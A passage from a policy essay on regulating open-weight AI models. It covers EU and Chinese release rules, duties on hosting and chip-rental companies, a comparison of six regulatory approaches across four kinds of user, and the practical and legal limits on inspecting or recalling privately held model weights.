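**European Union.** The AI Act doesn't require developers to get a licence before publishing a model's weights. It gives them lighter documentation duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information about the model's use under a free licence. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) criticises the EU for not demanding openness about training data in return. Developers of models that pose systemic risk don't get these lighter duties, and must assess and reduce the risks whether or not they publish the weights.

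China is tightening its controls on AI exports but still favours publication. The controls proposed on 16 October cover 23 AI technologies, including some used in models and agents. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source releases would get simplified licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Xie and Huang's article describes these licences as automatic. Companies must already register some transfers while the ministry works on the final rules.

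Releases of model weights have continued in China. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) calls the largest open-source model in the world. China could still become stricter. Chen Bing, a Chinese law scholar, has proposed keeping models that bear on national security closed in principle. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that President Xi Jinping praised openness in July but also called for "security and controllability".

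None of these governments checks what someone does with published weights at home, so their policies on release matter even more. MacCarthy argues that open-weight models should have to pass the same safety review as closed ones. The usual objection is that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, and the House committees put the cost of doing this to GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars. MacCarthy replies that closed models have the same weakness, but their developers can at least shut down a user's account.

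A review can test the model with its safeguards removed and decide whether to allow publication at all. That would be a real restriction, but one country can't impose it alone. Just Security, an online journal, published an argument that shutting down open-weight development in the United States would mainly move the rest of the world to Chinese models. American control of releases would still cause some delay whenever an American model was ahead, but the best open-weight models are currently Chinese.

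### Duties on hosting sites and cloud companies

Most people who modify a model get it from a website, and many rent chips to run it. A rule aimed at tools could therefore require these websites and chip rental companies to remove dangerous models, identify customers and act on complaints. New York and California took a similar approach to printed guns by regulating 3D printers instead of searching homes.

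MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail a safety review and to enforce the ban through hosting sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but also draws attention to companies that provide access to models. These suppliers see different things:

| Supplier | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
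|---|---|---|
| Site that hosts weights | The files, their description, the uploader's account and the number of downloads | What people do after downloading |
| Company that runs a model for customers | Requests, answers and account details | What customers do with the answers elsewhere |
| Company that rents out chips | The customer's payment details, the number of chips, the hours and the amount of network traffic | What the customer's model is doing, unless the company inspects the machine |

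A hosting site can examine the files it hosts, but there are many. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 100,000 modified versions on Hugging Face by March 2026. Spending an hour on each would take 50 full-time reviewers about a year. Automated tests would be faster, but they could miss a capability that only appears with particular scaffolding. The site also can't check modified models that their owners don't upload, and those are the ones a rule on private modification is meant to cover.

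Companies that rent out chips are in a better position. The government could require them to verify anyone who rents more than a certain number. That number would have to be set carefully, because a limit of 16 chips would catch someone running Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 but not someone who had compressed it to fit on 12. The companies could also keep records and respond when a victim traces an attack to their machines. They could do all of this without reading customers' files.

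Identity checks can still go badly wrong. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled the models for every customer because it couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time. A site that lets anyone download a file without an account would have to change much more than Anthropic, which had accounts for all its users. Just Security published the objection that such checks would destroy the core of open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

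People could also get around a restriction by renting computing power from a foreign company. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting sales of American AI chips to some third-party data centres abroad, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as limiting remote access to advanced chips and servers. The rule shows that the government believes it can control rented computing, but it is aimed at China rather than at Americans with modified models.

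### Four people under six rules

The rules differ most in whom they burden. Consider four people:

- A **hobbyist** trains a small model at home to sound like a pirate.
- A **safety researcher** trains a model to write malicious code, keeps it offline and studies how to detect such models.
- A **firm** runs a modified model on its own servers to answer customers' complaints.
- A **lone operator** runs thousands of copies to break into strangers' computers.

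| Rule | Hobbyist | Researcher | Firm | Lone operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punish only harmful acts | Free | Free | Free unless it breaks another law | Guilty once an attack begins, if police can find them |
| Duties for acting on outsiders | Free | Free while the model is offline | Duties if it sends replies without approval | Guilty of running agents without a log or identifier |
| Cap on computing power | Free | Probably free | May need a licence | Over the cap, unless they split the work |
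| Ban on named capabilities | Free | Needs permission | Free | Guilty if they trained the model for attacks, perhaps not if they use it unchanged |
| Control over release | Can use whatever is published | Loses access to unpublished models | Can use whatever is published | Limited to published, leaked or older models |
| Duties on suppliers | No check after downloading | Identity check if renting many chips | No check on its own servers | Identity check if renting, none if they own the chips |

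Every rule has almost no effect on hobbyists, so a government doesn't need a private-use exemption to protect them. It could instead write a rule that doesn't cover them.

The researcher and the lone operator are harder to separate because they may have identical model weights. A ban on named capabilities treats them alike unless the researcher gets permission, and independent researchers could wait months for permission or never get it. A rule on outside action separates them by what they do, so the researcher doesn't need permission.

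Computing power is a bad way to tell a firm from a criminal, because a large company using a model to answer complaints might use more chips than a criminal does. The firm can afford a licence and a log, and it already deals with regulators. A log might also help its customers if the model promised refunds that the firm wouldn't pay.

The lone operator breaks most of these rules, but the police usually still have to find them. Controls on model release, however, can leave the operator with a weaker model even if nobody knows who they are.

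### What can officials see from outside a home?

Very little of what happens on a home computer is visible from outside. Downloading a model leaves some trace, and an internet provider could notice a download as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which takes up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight. At the same precision, a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 8 gigabytes, less than many video games. Once a model is on the computer, the owner can fine-tune it without sending anything over the internet.

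Electricity use reveals only the largest machines. A data-centre chip can draw about 700 watts, so 24 of them can use nearly 17 kilowatts, roughly 14 times the average American household's use. One home graphics chip draws less than an electric heater, and about the same amount whether its owner is playing a game or running a hacking agent.

Courts may also restrict how officials find out what people do at home. Federal agents once used a thermal imager to detect heat from the lamps of a man growing cannabis in his house. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that this was a search and normally required a warrant. Using the same device to detect heat from computer chips in a house would presumably require one too.

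Officials have more evidence when a model acts on outsiders. Victims have records of the attack, internet providers can often connect an address to a customer, and cloud companies know who pays them. Purchases can also attract official attention, as when the government warned a Texan who might have bought a still. But most people who buy expensive chips want them for games, films or ordinary research, so a purchase alone is weak evidence.

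### What would searching private machines cost?

In the earlier example, ten of a model's 100,000 owners use it to cause harm in a year. If officials had a screening method that flagged nine of those ten and only 1% of the other owners, they would still search about 1,000 harmless people to find nine dangerous ones, or about 111 for each. These numbers are invented, but any search for something rare has this problem.

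Searching a home computer to inspect an AI model would also expose the owner's other files, and people who expect a search may stop asking their models about private matters. American police generally need a warrant based on probable cause for such a search, and owning a legal model doesn't give them probable cause. Routine inspections would therefore need a registration system or a change in the law.

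A search might not reveal what a modification does either. Police can check whether a model file differs from the published version by computing a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. But training a model to talk like a pirate or compressing it to fit on a smaller computer also changes the hash. Someone has to test the model to find out what the change does.

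A ban on dangerous private modifications would therefore mostly serve as an extra charge against people the police already suspected for other reasons. It might also deter law-abiding people, which is useful if they would otherwise cause accidents. It would rarely stop someone who told nobody about the modification and hadn't yet attacked anyone.

### Why can't anyone recall the weights?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't switch off a copy that someone has downloaded. The owner can copy the file to a disk, disconnect the computer and run the model for as long as the hardware lasts. A government usually won't know who has a copy.

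The House committees compare this with removing Chinese telecoms equipment from American networks, for which Congress set up a programme costing about $5 billion. That equipment was expensive to replace, but officials could find it. People can rename an AI model, alter it and build it into other products, and the House Homeland Security Committee considers those versions far harder to trace. Sharma adds that a ban on downloading may not be lawful in the United States.

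MacCarthy thinks a ban would still be worthwhile because it would drive dangerous models underground and make them unattractive to ordinary users. He points out that gun bans don't disarm every criminal either. He is probably right that most people would stop using a banned model. But bad actors could copy the weights directly from one another and run the smaller models on a good home computer. Contrary to what he writes, they wouldn't have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud company's servers, so a ban would mostly take models away from harmless owners.

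Model weights can become less dangerous over time, though. A hacking model can break into fewer systems as software companies fix the flaws it can find and people install the fixes, although its owner can slow this decline with further training or better scaffolding. A model that helps someone make a virus may stay dangerous for much longer, because a new vaccine takes far longer to reach everyone than a software update. That is a reason to be stricter about releasing models with biological skills than models that can hack.
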